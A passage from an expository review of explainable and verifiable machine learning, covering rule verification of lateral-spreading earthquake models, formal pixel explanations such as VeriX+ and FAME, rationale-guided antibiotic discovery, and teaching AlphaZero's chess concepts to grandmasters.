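Kumar checked XGBoost models and explainable boosting machines (EBMs). EBMs, the kind of readable model that Caruana's team used for pneumonia, have a curve for each variable and a surface for each pair. Some of the models Kumar checked had monotone constraints, which force the output to move in only one direction as a variable increases.

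| Model | Rules obeyed | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no constraints | None | 82.5% |
| XGBoost, constraints on groundwater, distance and shaking | B | 69.3% |
| EBM, no constraints | None | 80.1% |
| EBM, constraint on shaking | B | 70.5% |
| EBM, constraints on all four variables | B, C, D | 67.2% |

A constraint on direction can enforce rule B but not the others. It can make the risk fall as groundwater gets deeper, for example, but it can't guarantee that the risk has fallen far enough by 5 m.

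The constraints reduce accuracy by about 13 percentage points in each family of models. Always predicting "no spreading" would be right about 58% of the time, and the EBM's advantage over that baseline shrinks from about 22 points to 9.

The solver detects violations but doesn't measure how serious they are. The unconstrained XGBoost model broke rule C with a probability of 54%, and only in a strip from 2.500 to 2.505 km from a free face, on almost level ground. Kumar also tested the model on an even grid of 1.6 billion inputs. That test took 184 seconds and found no violation, while the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. Testing can easily miss such a small region, since the grid points were about 16 m apart and the strip was 5 m wide. But a 5 m error around a hand-chosen threshold hardly matters in practice, and the model would probably have passed if the rule had started at 2.51 km.

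The fully constrained EBM came just as close to obeying rule A. Its counterexample had groundwater at 5.003 m and a probability of 50.3%.

XGBoost's violations of rule A were more serious. Kumar tried seven thresholds from 3 to 6 m, and the model broke the rule at every one. At one input with groundwater at 5.65 m, it gave a 91% probability of spreading. An engineer who cares only about large violations can query for, say, f > 2 (a probability above about 88%) instead of f > 0.

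### A violation that SHAP ranked last

Kumar used the 91% prediction to compare the solver with SHAP. The input was 1.21 km from a free face, on a slope of 4.86%, with shaking of 0.51 g. SHAP divided the prediction as follows:

| Variable | Contribution to the log odds |
|---|---|
| Distance to free face | +1.67 |
| Shaking | +0.61 |
| Slope | +0.52 |
| Groundwater depth | −0.12 |

Groundwater depth comes last in the list, although it is the reason the prediction violates the geotechnical rule. Kumar argues that an engineer reading the list would see a nearby river, strong shaking and a steep slope, and accept the prediction.

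SHAP correctly showed the model's fault, which was that it gave depth almost no weight. An engineer who had written down beforehand that water at 5.65 m should rule out spreading would have objected to a contribution of −0.12. The example mainly shows the danger of reading an explanation without a prior expectation.

The solver still has an important advantage over SHAP, because someone using SHAP must first choose an input to explain. Few recorded sites would have led an engineer to choose this input, since only 117 of the 6,505 sites in the 2024 data had groundwater deeper than 3.7 m.

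A counterexample proves that at least one input with groundwater below 5 m violates rule A. Kumar overstates this result by writing that verification proves that *any* such input does. The two-tree model breaks the rule at every deep-groundwater site within 1 km of a free face, but not at sites farther away. Counting the real sites that XGBoost gets wrong would take a different test, such as running it on all the recorded sites with deep groundwater.

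### What a proof covers

A proof that a model obeys a rule holds only inside the input ranges Kumar chose, which contain all but two of the recorded sites. Those ranges include shaking only up to 0.57 g, so the proof does not cover stronger shaking.

The ranges also allow combinations that may never occur. The fully constrained EBM's counterexample was a site 3 m from a free face with groundwater 5 m down, which would require an unusually high bank. Chemists face the same problem when they define an applicability domain by drawing a box around the data. Kumar suggests keeping counterexamples close to recorded sites, which would make them more realistic but would give up the guarantee for the rest of the ranges.

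Even a complete proof concerns the model and not the ground. A model that predicted "no spreading" everywhere would obey all four rules.

A developer could also make a model satisfy rules A, C and D without retraining it, by adding a line of code that changes any forbidden "yes" to "no". This would barely affect accuracy, because so few sites fall in those regions, and the four in rule C's region did not spread anyway. Adding the line to the EBM with a constraint on shaking would satisfy all four rules at an accuracy close to 70.5%, higher than the fully constrained model's, but it would not improve how the model makes predictions for other inputs.

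### Why true rules would cost accuracy

The constrained models predicted worse, although a model that obeys the rules might be expected to predict better if the rules are right. Rules A, C and D cover too few sites to explain the drop. Most of it comes from rule B. Constraining shaking alone lowered the EBM's score from 80.1% to 70.5%.

Kumar says that the reversed effect of shaking was confined to regions with little data. The loss of accuracy suggests it was more widespread, because 13 points is about 190 of the 1,459 test sites. Some of the loss may be a side effect of training, since the constraint limits each tree separately, even where other trees would have made up for a fall in its output. But a pattern that helps with so many sites must be common in the data.

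One possible reason is a missing variable. Clay resists liquefaction much better than loose sand, and none of the four inputs records the type of soil. Suppose that 60% of sandy sites spread at 0.42 g and 80% at 0.52 g, while for clay the figures are 5% and 10%. Stronger shaking is worse for both. But if 80% of the sites with weaker shaking are sandy and only 20% of those with stronger shaking are, the overall shares are

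at 0.42 g: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5% = 49%
at 0.52 g: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%

A model without soil type as an input predicts most accurately if its output falls as shaking increases. Rule B would then be false of the most accurate model these inputs allow, even though it is true of the ground. The asthma rule arose similarly, because the pneumonia data did not record intensive care.

In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) suspect that soil is the missing factor. Only 2 of the 21 training sites with groundwater shallower than 0.7 m had spread, although shallow groundwater should make spreading more likely. Only 2 of the 35 sites with both groundwater shallower than 1.2 m and shaking above 0.51 g had spread.

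Adding soil measurements has had mixed results. Hsiao, Rathje and Kumar (2025), in *Investigating the Effect of CPT in Lateral Spreading Prediction Using Explainable AI*, used readings from a probe pushed 10 m into the ground and compressed each profile of 200 values into ten numbers. Accuracy rose from 79% to 83%. In the 2024 study, simpler summaries of the soil lowered accuracy slightly, and the reversed effect of shaking remained. Either soil is only part of the explanation or those summaries left out important information. Adding soil data to the constrained models and checking whether the 13-point gap narrows would be a more direct test.

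The model may also have used shaking as a clue to location. All the data come from one earthquake, in which shaking varied little, and a cluster of strongly shaken sites lay on high ground away from the river. A model could therefore learn which shaking values belonged to which neighbourhoods.

Rathje and Durante, who helped compile the data, had foreseen a problem of this kind. In *On the Use of Machine Learning Techniques to Predict Lateral Spreading Displacement* (2020), they left shaking out because it varied so little that it could mislead a model. Using only groundwater, distance and slope, their model was right about 88% of the time on 1,702 sites. It automatically obeys rule B, because its output never falls as shaking rises. It might do worse on Kumar's larger set of sites, but its results suggest that a model may be able to obey rule B and still be highly accurate. However, it would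 be useless for comparing a weak earthquake with a strong one, even though it obeys the rule.

Some of the recorded outcomes may also be wrong. In one area with shaking of 0.43 to 0.47 g, the images showed spreading at 77% of the higher sites, but ground surveyors recorded minor liquefaction and no apparent sideways movement. If the surveyors were right, the constrained models lost some of their accuracy by disagreeing with incorrect labels. The 0.3 m threshold also creates doubtful cases. One site counted as an error for the 2024 model had moved 0.259 m. Another counted error was a site that had spread 2.1 km from the river, but it was near a small stream that the distance variable left out.

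Established engineering methods also perform poorly on this earthquake. *Evaluation of the Lateral Displacement Index Framework for Regional-scale Liquefaction Hazard Assessment* reports that a widely used method gave acceptable estimates for only 27% of 1,683 soil profiles, with a false-positive rate of 45%. This is a reason to doubt that the four rules are enough for a model.

Editing a model by hand reduced accuracy less than training it with constraints. In their 2026 study, Hsiao and colleagues redrew an EBM's curves for groundwater, shaking and distance, and replaced the parts of the related surfaces that differed most from what the new curves implied. Accuracy fell from 79.9% to 75.0%. The comparison with Kumar's 13-point drop isn't exact, because this model also used elevation. The team didn't edit the elevation curve and surfaces, which could still contain some of the same unexplained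 patterns. Nobody proved that the edited model obeys any rule throughout its ranges.

One site 90 m from the river had shaking of 0.52 g and did not spread. The original model predicted this correctly, mainly because it scored that combination of distance and shaking at −3.7. The edited model scored the combination at +3.2, for reasons an engineer would accept, and wrongly predicted spreading.

Which model is better depends on what it is used for. The unconstrained model best matches the February 2011 record. For a future earthquake, it could predict less damage in the places that shake hardest, and a test on the same city and earthquake can't show how often that prediction would be wrong.

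### Explanations that guarantee an output

Solvers can also produce explanations. A formal explanation, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of inputs that is enough to guarantee the model's answer. For a site x* where the model predicts spreading, a set S of variables qualifies if

for every x in the chosen ranges: xⱼ = x*ⱼ for all j in S ⇒ f(x) > 0

If the variables in S keep their actual values, the prediction stays the same whatever values the others take. To find such a set, the software starts with all the variables fixed and frees them one at a time, keeping in the set any whose release would allow the prediction to change.

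In the two-tree model, a site with groundwater at 1 m, a river at 0.5 km and shaking of 0.45 g has an output of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Distance alone guarantees a prediction of spreading, because h₂ is then 0.2 and h₁ is never below −0.1. Depth and shaking together also guarantee it, because h₁ is then 0.5 and h₂ is never below −0.3, but neither is enough alone. Both explanations are minimal, meaning that nothing can be removed from them without losing the guarantee. Only the first is a minimum explanation, the smallest one possible.

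An explanation like this would have helped with the groundwater violation. If distance alone guarantees a prediction of spreading, the model makes that prediction at any groundwater depth, including below 5 m. So a formal explanation that leaves out groundwater depth proves that the model breaks rule A, whereas a small SHAP score only suggests it.

Neural networks that read images are much harder to analyse. Few sets of pixels would guarantee an answer if all the others could change completely, so researchers allow only small changes. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, a system that lets each pixel outside the explanation vary by 1% or 5%, depending on the dataset. It first estimates which pixels matter least, then tries to remove them from the explanation in large batches, splitting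 a batch whenever the answer could change. For a network that recognises road signs, the average explanation shrank from 569 pixels with the previous version to 356, and the time to find it fell from 1,898 seconds to 251.

A later method, FAME, by Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, replaces most of the exact checks with quick, cautious estimates. For each rival answer i, it calculates a limit bᵢ on how far the rival's score can exceed the current answer's when no pixel changes, and the most that each pixel j could add, cᵢⱼ. It can safely release a set of pixels A if

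bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every rival i, summing over the pixels j in A

If b is −1 for the only rival and three pixels could add 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, FAME can release any two of them but not all three. Testing the pixels one by one would miss this, because each looks safe to release on its own. After each round, FAME recalculates the limits and tries to release more pixels.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared the two methods on four networks:

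| Network | VeriX+ | FAME |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s |
| Road signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s |
| Road signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s |

FAME was always faster than VeriX+ and usually gave smaller explanations, although its cautious estimates can leave in pixels that an exact check would remove. Its explanations can still be smaller because VeriX+ finds a minimal explanation, which isn't necessarily the smallest possible. The FAME team also produced explanations for a ResNet, a deeper kind of network that exact methods can't yet handle. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues instead train tree models in a form that is easy to verify.

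These guarantees are much narrower than Kumar's, applying to one image and to changes so small that a person might not notice them. They are also hard to compare with an expert's expectations, because nobody would give 322 pixels scattered over a road sign as a reason.

An input can also have more than one correct explanation. For one image of a 30 mph sign, the older version of VeriX returned 276 pixels, many of them in the background, while VeriX+ returned 117, mostly around the number. Both sets guaranteed the same network's answer, and they differed only because the two versions tried the pixels in a different order. An expert might have rejected the network after seeing the first set and approved it after seeing the second.

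### Using the size of an explanation as a warning

The size of a formal explanation can be useful even when its content isn't. If a model is close to changing its answer, the software must hold more pixels fixed to keep that answer from changing. Wu and colleagues found that one digit classifier's explanations averaged 177 pixels when the classifier was right and 399 when it was wrong.

They then gave another digit classifier cropped, greyscale images of road signs and everyday objects, which were kinds of image it had never seen. Explanation size separated these from real digits with an AUC of 0.98 for the road signs and 0.93 for the objects. This was better than using the network's confidence, a common way to spot unfamiliar inputs.

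This check needs no expert, so it could work where nobody knows what a good reason looks like. But road signs are easy to tell from digits, and an X-ray from an unfamiliar hospital would be a harder and more realistic test. Each explanation for this classifier took about 40 seconds to compute, which is slow for a warning system.

### Rules that nobody can write down

A solver can check a rule only if someone has stated it in terms of the model's inputs and outputs, such as "groundwater deeper than 5 m." It can't check "base the diagnosis on the lungs," because no formula picks out the lungs in every possible arrangement of pixels. Chemists could write a checkable rule for the invented binding data but not for a real protein.

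The limit affected even the earthquake models. In the EBM that Hsiao and colleagues edited, the surface for elevation and shaking originally had more influence than any other term. They left that surface unedited because nobody knew what shape it should have. Elevation has no direct physical link to spreading and may stand in for soil type or distance from the river. Kumar chose four variables whose effects an engineer could state as rules, and did not include elevation. The solver could have handled a fifth variable, but it would have had no rule about elevation to check.

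## Testing a model's explanation in the laboratory to find antibiotics

Chemists looking for a new kind of antibiotic have no rule to check a model against, because they don't know beforehand which structures will work. But they can buy a molecule, add it to bacteria and see whether the bacteria grow. Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, used such experiments to test a model's explanations as well as its predictions. The explanations identified small parts of molecules, and the team tested whether new molecules containing those parts stopped bacteria from growing.

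### From 12 million compounds to 283

The team first measured the effect of 39,312 compounds on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that can cause abscesses and sepsis. Only 512, about 1.3%, counted as active. The team also measured how toxic the compounds were to human liver, muscle and lung cells.

They then trained graph neural networks to predict each of these results from a compound's structure. Such a network gives each atom or bond a list of numbers and repeatedly updates each list using its neighbours' lists. It then combines the lists into a single score, here between 0 and 1. The team averaged the scores of several networks to reduce the effect of chance in training.

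| Stage | Number of compounds |
|---|---|
| Measured in the laboratory for training | 39,312 |
| Scored by the networks | 12,076,365 |
| High predicted activity and low predicted toxicity | 3,646 |
| Also structurally novel, with no undesirable chemical groups | 1,261 |
| Tested in the laboratory | 283 |

The novelty filter removed compounds that resemble existing antibiotics. Experts could have judged those compounds most easily, because experts know much less about other structures.

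### How the search finds a rationale

For a compound with a high score, the search looks for a rationale, a small part of the molecule that the networks would also score highly on its own. *An explainable deep learning platform for molecular discovery* (Wong, Omori and colleagues, 2025) is a step-by-step protocol for other laboratories. It requires a rationale to be one connected piece, with no more than a chosen number of atoms and a predicted activity of its own above a threshold.

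A molecule has far too many parts to try them all, so the team used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that the Go program AlphaGo also used to choose moves. The search starts with the whole molecule and deletes one bond or ring at a time. After each deletion, the networks score what is left. At every step the search moves to the smaller structure s with the highest value of

( W(s) + c × R(s) ) / ( 1 + N(s) )

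R(s) is the predicted activity of that structure. N(s) is the number of times the search has passed through it, and W(s) is the total predicted activity of the final pieces that those passes reached. The number c sets how much weight the immediate score gets relative to the long-term results.

Suppose the search can delete either a side chain or a ring, and c is 1. Deleting the side chain leaves a structure that scores 0.5, and three earlier passes through that structure ended in pieces whose scores total 1.2. This option's value is (1.2 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.425. Deleting the ring leaves a structure that scores 0.4 and that the search has never visited, so its value is 0.4. The search deletes the side chain because that option has the higher value. If this pass ends in a piece that scores only 0.1, that option's value falls to (1.3 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.36, and next time the search will try deleting the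 ring. The search therefore favours routes that have worked well without ignoring the others.

The same search works with other models that score molecules. *AdaptMol* (2025) applies it to a model designed to learn from few examples. It limits rationales to 20 atoms and lets the search delete only outer rings and outer bonds that aren't part of an aromatic ring. These restrictions keep the remaining piece chemically valid.

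Because the search involves chance, rationales from similar molecules can differ by an atom or two. Researchers therefore look for the largest structure that similar rationales share, and treat the compounds containing it as a candidate class. They use rationales rather than looking directly for structures shared by high-scoring compounds because a rationale must score highly by itself, while a shared structure may have little to do with the compounds' scores.

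This makes a rationale faithful only in the sense that the networks do give that piece a high score. Unlike one of the solver's formal explanations, it doesn't guarantee a high score for every molecule that contains the piece, because something else in the molecule may lower the score. Another part of the same molecule might also score above the threshold. Since a rationale is a single connected piece, it can't express a rule that requires two separate groups or forbids a group, as several of the invented binding rules used by McCloskey and colleagues do.

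### Testing the explanation instead of judging it

For some known drugs, experts could judge the rationales against what they already knew. Amoxicillin owes its activity to its β-lactam ring, a four-membered ring that also occurs in penicillin. Wong and colleagues' rationale for amoxicillin overlapped with this ring, and their rationale for cefmenoxime with the core structure that makes cephalosporin antibiotics work. These matches are reassuring, but the training data probably contained many similar drugs.

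Experts have no expectations to compare a new structure against. The rationale is still useful because it implies that other molecules with the same structure will also tend to stop the bacteria from growing. A chemist can test this without judging whether the structure looks right, an option that doctors studying the asthma rule did not have.

Laboratory results are an imperfect ground truth. When the team measured the 39,312 compounds twice, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.8. But the measurement errors are unrelated to what the model learned or what a chemist expected, so they are unlikely to favour the explanation.

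Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds and found that the active ones were concentrated in the classes the rationales had suggested. One class stood out because it worked against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, two kinds of bacteria that common antibiotics often fail to kill, and the bacteria did not develop substantial resistance to it. In mice, it reduced the amount of MRSA in skin infections and deeper thigh infections. According to Nature's *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023), a briefing by Felix Wong and James Collins, the mouse results came from one of two compounds that shared the rationale.

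How much credit the rationales deserve depends on what they are compared with. Wong and Collins write that their approach "substantially increases true discovery rates". Lynn Silver, a consultant who commented on the work for Nature, was more guarded, saying that it "may well improve the odds" compared with random screening. Random screening is an easy standard to beat, because only about one in 77 compounds in the original collection was active, and a model without explanations could beat it too.

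Measuring what the rationales contribute requires comparing high-scoring compounds that have a rationale with equally high-scoring compounds that don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of random compounds work, compared with 10% of high-scoring compounds without a rationale and 20% of those with one. The model's scores then account for the rise from 1% to 10%, and the rationales for at most the rise from 10% to 20%. The rationales may account for less if compounds that have one also tend to score higher, because a chemist might then do just as well by ignoring the rationales and testing the highest-scoring compounds.

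Two successes within a class are also weaker evidence than two unrelated successes. Compounds that share a large structure often behave alike, so a second success is less surprising after the first.

In the protocol, Wong and colleagues warn that more than half of the compounds a model selects as antibiotics typically prove inactive, and they advise laboratories to test every prediction. This failure rate is acceptable in a search, where a failed test does little harm and one good compound can make up for many bad ones, but it would not be acceptable for the lymphoma or earthquake models, whose users act on individual predictions.

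A rationale also explains only the predicted activity against bacteria, so a molecule can contain the right structure and still poison human cells. The team used separate networks to predict toxicity and didn't search those for rationales.

### Compounds that nobody tested

The team tested about one in 43,000 of the compounds the networks scored, and nearly all of these had high scores. The experiments can therefore show how often the networks are wrong when they predict activity, but very little about the active compounds they miss. If one in a thousand of the low-scoring compounds worked, the search would have missed about 12,000 active compounds.

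The 283 compounds included 30 with low predicted activity, but 30 is too few to test whether the networks can correctly identify inactive compounds. If 1.3% of compounds are active, as in the training data, 30 compounds picked at random would all be inactive about two times in three. Even if all 30 were inactive, that would be only weak evidence that the networks had this ability.

Adding the laboratory results to the training data, as the protocol suggests, mainly helps the networks learn from compounds they wrongly predicted would work. They won't learn about active compounds they scored too low unless someone deliberately tests more low-scoring compounds.

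The 12 million compounds are a tiny fraction of the possible drug-like compounds, which an estimate cited by Wong and colleagues puts at 10⁶⁰, and many compounds in commercial collections share the same few structures. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* similarly notes that natural products, the molecules that living things make, are structurally complex and poorly represented in typical screening collections. A class of antibiotics unlike anything in the training data might get a low score, and researchers would then never look for its rationale.

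### From a substructure to a mechanism

The networks learned to predict only whether a compound stopped bacterial growth. Compounds that stopped growth had the same label whether they damaged the cell wall, blocked an enzyme or did something else. Wong and Collins therefore call their models "mechanism agnostic". A rationale does not indicate how the compound works.

The team investigated how the compounds work in separate experiments. Bacteria maintain a difference in protons and electric charge across their cell membrane, called the proton motive force, and use it to make ATP, which stores energy for the cell. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong says there is "pretty strong evidence" that the new compounds destroy this difference in bacteria without substantially damaging human cell membranes.

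Halicin, an antibiotic candidate that Collins's laboratory discovered in 2020, appears to work in a similar way but has a quite different structure. The mechanism is therefore not unique to the structure in the rationale, and researchers could not have worked out either one from the other alone.

Part of a rationale may also have no effect and only tend to accompany the part that works, as ethers did in Sundar and Colwell's data. Buying more compounds from similar collections might not reveal this, because the two groups would keep appearing together. The class would pass its laboratory test even though the explanation had highlighted the wrong atoms.

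Chemists can address this by making new versions of an active compound. If the explanation is right, the activity should disappear when they change only the rationale and mostly survive when they change only the rest of the molecule. This takes more work than McCloskey and colleagues' alterations did, because someone has to make each molecule and test it on bacteria. A few results could still mislead, since a small change may also stop a compound from entering the cell.

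*Generative Deep Learning Pipeline Yields Potent Gram-Negative Antibiotics* illustrates how much work it takes to establish a mechanism. The researchers used one model to generate new molecules and others, together with a chemist, to choose among them. They made 11 of the molecules, and one, a nitrofuran, worked well against MRSA. They then selected 48 variants of it, 17 of which were active against *E. coli*.

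Bacterial enzymes called nitroreductases convert nitrofurans, a known class of antibiotics, into a damaging form, so the researchers expected this mechanism. They cut down the molecule's structure to see which parts it needed, and tested it on bacteria whose nitroreductases they had blocked or removed. They also compared how the best variant changed the proteins in *E. coli* with the changes that existing antibiotics cause, and found that its effects closely resembled those of two older nitrofurans. All of this evidence supported the expected mechanism, but it came from laboratory experiments rather than from an explanation of the model.

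### Whether the search needed an explanation

Researchers have also found antibiotics with models that produced no explanations. The model that led to halicin was trained on just 2,335 compounds, and its developers had little idea at the time why it selected halicin. *Pre-trained molecular representations enable antimicrobial discovery* describes a model that selected three drugs designed to act on human targets. Laboratory tests then confirmed that all three could inhibit *S. aureus*.

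Reviewers draw different lessons from this history. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* calls the move from unexplained models to explainable ones "a pivotal maturation". *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* generally argues for explanations based on mechanism, but it accepts halicin as a counterexample because experiments on several bacteria and on infected mice made the discovery credible without such an explanation.

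The second view fits the evidence better, at least for deciding whether a particular compound works, because a laboratory test can show that without an explanation from the model. Rationales are more useful for deciding what to test next. Many high-scoring compounds are nearly identical, and a chemist who knows which structure they share can buy a few examples of each class instead of dozens from one. The structure also gives chemists something to modify once a compound has worked.

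The 2025 protocol was meant to let other laboratories do this in as little as one to two weeks, without writing code. In its worked example, the networks were trained on 2,335 compounds, 151 of them active, and then scored another 100,000. Of these, 383 combined high predicted activity with low predicted toxicity, and 182 remained after the filters for novelty and undesirable chemical groups. Wong and colleagues acknowledge in the protocol that people often regard such explanations as after-the-fact rationalisations, and that understanding how a model reaches its predictions would require other methods. They also leave open whether SHAP would identify the same structures. If it identified different ones, chemists could test compounds containing each set of structures to see which method predicted activity better.

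Some of the same researchers have since used AI for more of the search. In *MoLRSI* (2026), Wengong Jin, Collins and others describe an AI agent that designs antibiotics and proteins, but people still tested the antibiotics in the laboratory.

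## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

Researchers can test an explanation of a chess strategy by teaching it to a player and seeing whether the player improves, without knowing beforehand what a good explanation would look like. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes teaching as the strongest test of an AI's explanations, provided that people can afterwards solve problems they couldn't solve before.

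The rules of chess are fully known, but there are too many positions for anyone to check, and the best programs play much better than any person. If a grandmaster (a holder of the game's highest title) objects to one of these programs' moves, the grandmaster is usually wrong. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for unfamiliar ideas inside AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing itself. They then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters.

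### Finding a concept in AlphaZero's internal activity

AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. It combines this network with Monte Carlo tree search, which Wong and colleagues also used to trim molecules. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and many inferior ones.

McGrath and colleagues had already found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's internal activity. Schut's team assumed that an unknown concept would also appear there as a direction, meaning a list v with one weight for each unit in a layer of the network. Multiplying each unit's activity by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The team looked for the v with the smallest total weight, Σ|vᵢ|, that satisfies

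v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the layer's activity at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of an inferior line. If the point of a plan is to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. An all-zero v would satisfy the formula as written, so a useful search also needs a minimum gap between the two sides.

Suppose a layer has two units and the minimum gap is 1. The first unit's activity is higher by 2 in the preferred line at both steps. The second unit's is higher by 1 at the first step and lower by 1 at the second. The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0), which gives the second unit zero weight because its activity isn't consistently higher in either line.

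The team started with positions from AlphaZero's own games where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because an idea that only the stronger version had learned was more likely to be advanced. For each concept, the team then collected other positions in which the same vector v separated the preferred line from an inferior one at every step. These positions became puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

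### Filtering for teachable and novel concepts

Many of the directions were useless or already familiar, so the team applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another network could learn. The team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some of the concept's positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

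The student learned a concept faster from that concept's puzzles than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of puzzles, it reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach through self-play. But students trained on a concept's puzzles also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so some of what they learned was useful well beyond the concept.

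The second filter was novelty. The team ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in which its activity varied for each. The novelty score measures how much worse the human directions are at reconstructing the concept:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢ hᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢ aᵢ‖²

The hᵢ are the first k directions from human games, and the aᵢ are the first k from AlphaZero's. The weights βᵢ and γᵢ are chosen to minimize each error. For example, if v is (0.6, 0.8), the first human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's first is (0, 1), then with k = 1 the error is 0.64 for the human direction and 0.36 for AlphaZero's, so the novelty score is 0.28. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the earlier filter. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

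A concept can pass the novelty filter without being new to grandmasters. The filter compares games, and a player may understand an idea that rarely gets played, perhaps because opponents avoid it or because it is too hard to calculate during a game.

### What the four players did

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each of them worked on a different set of three or four concepts, in three phases:

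1. They solved four puzzles per concept and wrote down their reasoning.
2. They studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of the lines it had calculated.
3. They solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The team randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last phases. It never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to, or described any concept in words. According to the 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the players worked at home with time limits of two hours, one hour and two hours for the three phases. A correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as a mistake.

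| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Overall, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's moves and 47% afterwards. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

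The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one found a solution "hard to spot" even after seeing it. The change in their scores is better evidence than these comments, because an idea can impress an expert without being one AlphaZero uses.

### A bishop move that weakened the king

In one puzzle from the first phase, a grandmaster playing White moved a bishop to the square e3. This is a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead, and its main line continued:

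| Moves | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9.Bg5 h6 | Black pushes a pawn from h7 to h6 to drive the bishop away. |
| 10.Be3 O-O | The bishop retreats to e3 and Black castles, moving the king towards that pawn. |
| 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 | The players exchange knights, and White's queen takes a pawn. |
| 12...Ng4 | Black's knight moves aside, exposing the queen to the bishop behind it. |
| 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4 | White takes the knight, gives up the queen and captures the bishop that took it. |

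The bishop ends up on e3 either way, and the only difference is that Black's pawn stands on h6 instead of h7. White sacrifices a queen, usually valued at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. The sacrifice loses if the pawn is on h7, but with the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White stands better.

A second puzzle for this concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The player who worked on the concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards.

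Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term goals, often by improving the position of one's own pieces. This description is broad enough to fit much of good chess. They also compared the concept with known ones and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but they acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

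### Whether the players learned the concepts

Chance is not the most likely explanation for the improvement, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error measures how much the average would vary by chance, and 0.12 looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, all in whole puzzles, so the standard error for an average of 0.85 can't be below about 0.32. The gain would still be more than twice that, but this calculation treats the results for the 13 concepts as independent, although they came from only four people.

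Practice is harder to rule out, because there was no control group. By the last phase, the players had spent an hour looking at solutions that broke the usual principles of chess. They could have solved more puzzles just by distrusting the first natural move. Schut and colleagues accept that this may account for some of the gain, but argue that elite players are hard to influence in this way because they already look for ideas that aren't obvious. That may be true in their own games, but in the first phase the players didn't yet know how often the obvious move would be wrong.

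The players may also have learned something useful about AlphaZero's general style, as the student networks apparently did. Go players improved after DeepMind's AlphaGo appeared, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), so people can evidently learn from a stronger program without anyone extracting concepts for them. A control group could study AlphaZero's solutions to equally difficult puzzles about other concepts and then take the same final test. If it improved just as much, there would be no reason to credit the chosen concepts in particular. The team published all the study's puzzles, so other researchers could run this comparison with other strong players, but they can't re-examine the original answers, which remain private.

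*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, raises a different doubt. Its author thinks grandmasters often know an idea and see that it might apply, but reject it because they miss a critical move several steps later. The bishop puzzle fits this account, since provoking a pawn move is a familiar idea and the queen sacrifice is the hard part. An hour's study is unlikely to have made world-class players much better at calculating, so this account doesn't explain the improvement by itself. But studying the solutions might have persuaded them to calculate strange moves further before dismissing them.

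A more direct test would ask players to recognise the concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests showing a person new positions and checking whether they can predict the concept's value in each. For AlphaZero, researchers could show a player two lines of play and ask which scores higher on v. If both lines were equally surprising, a player who had learned only to expect surprising moves should do no better than guessing.

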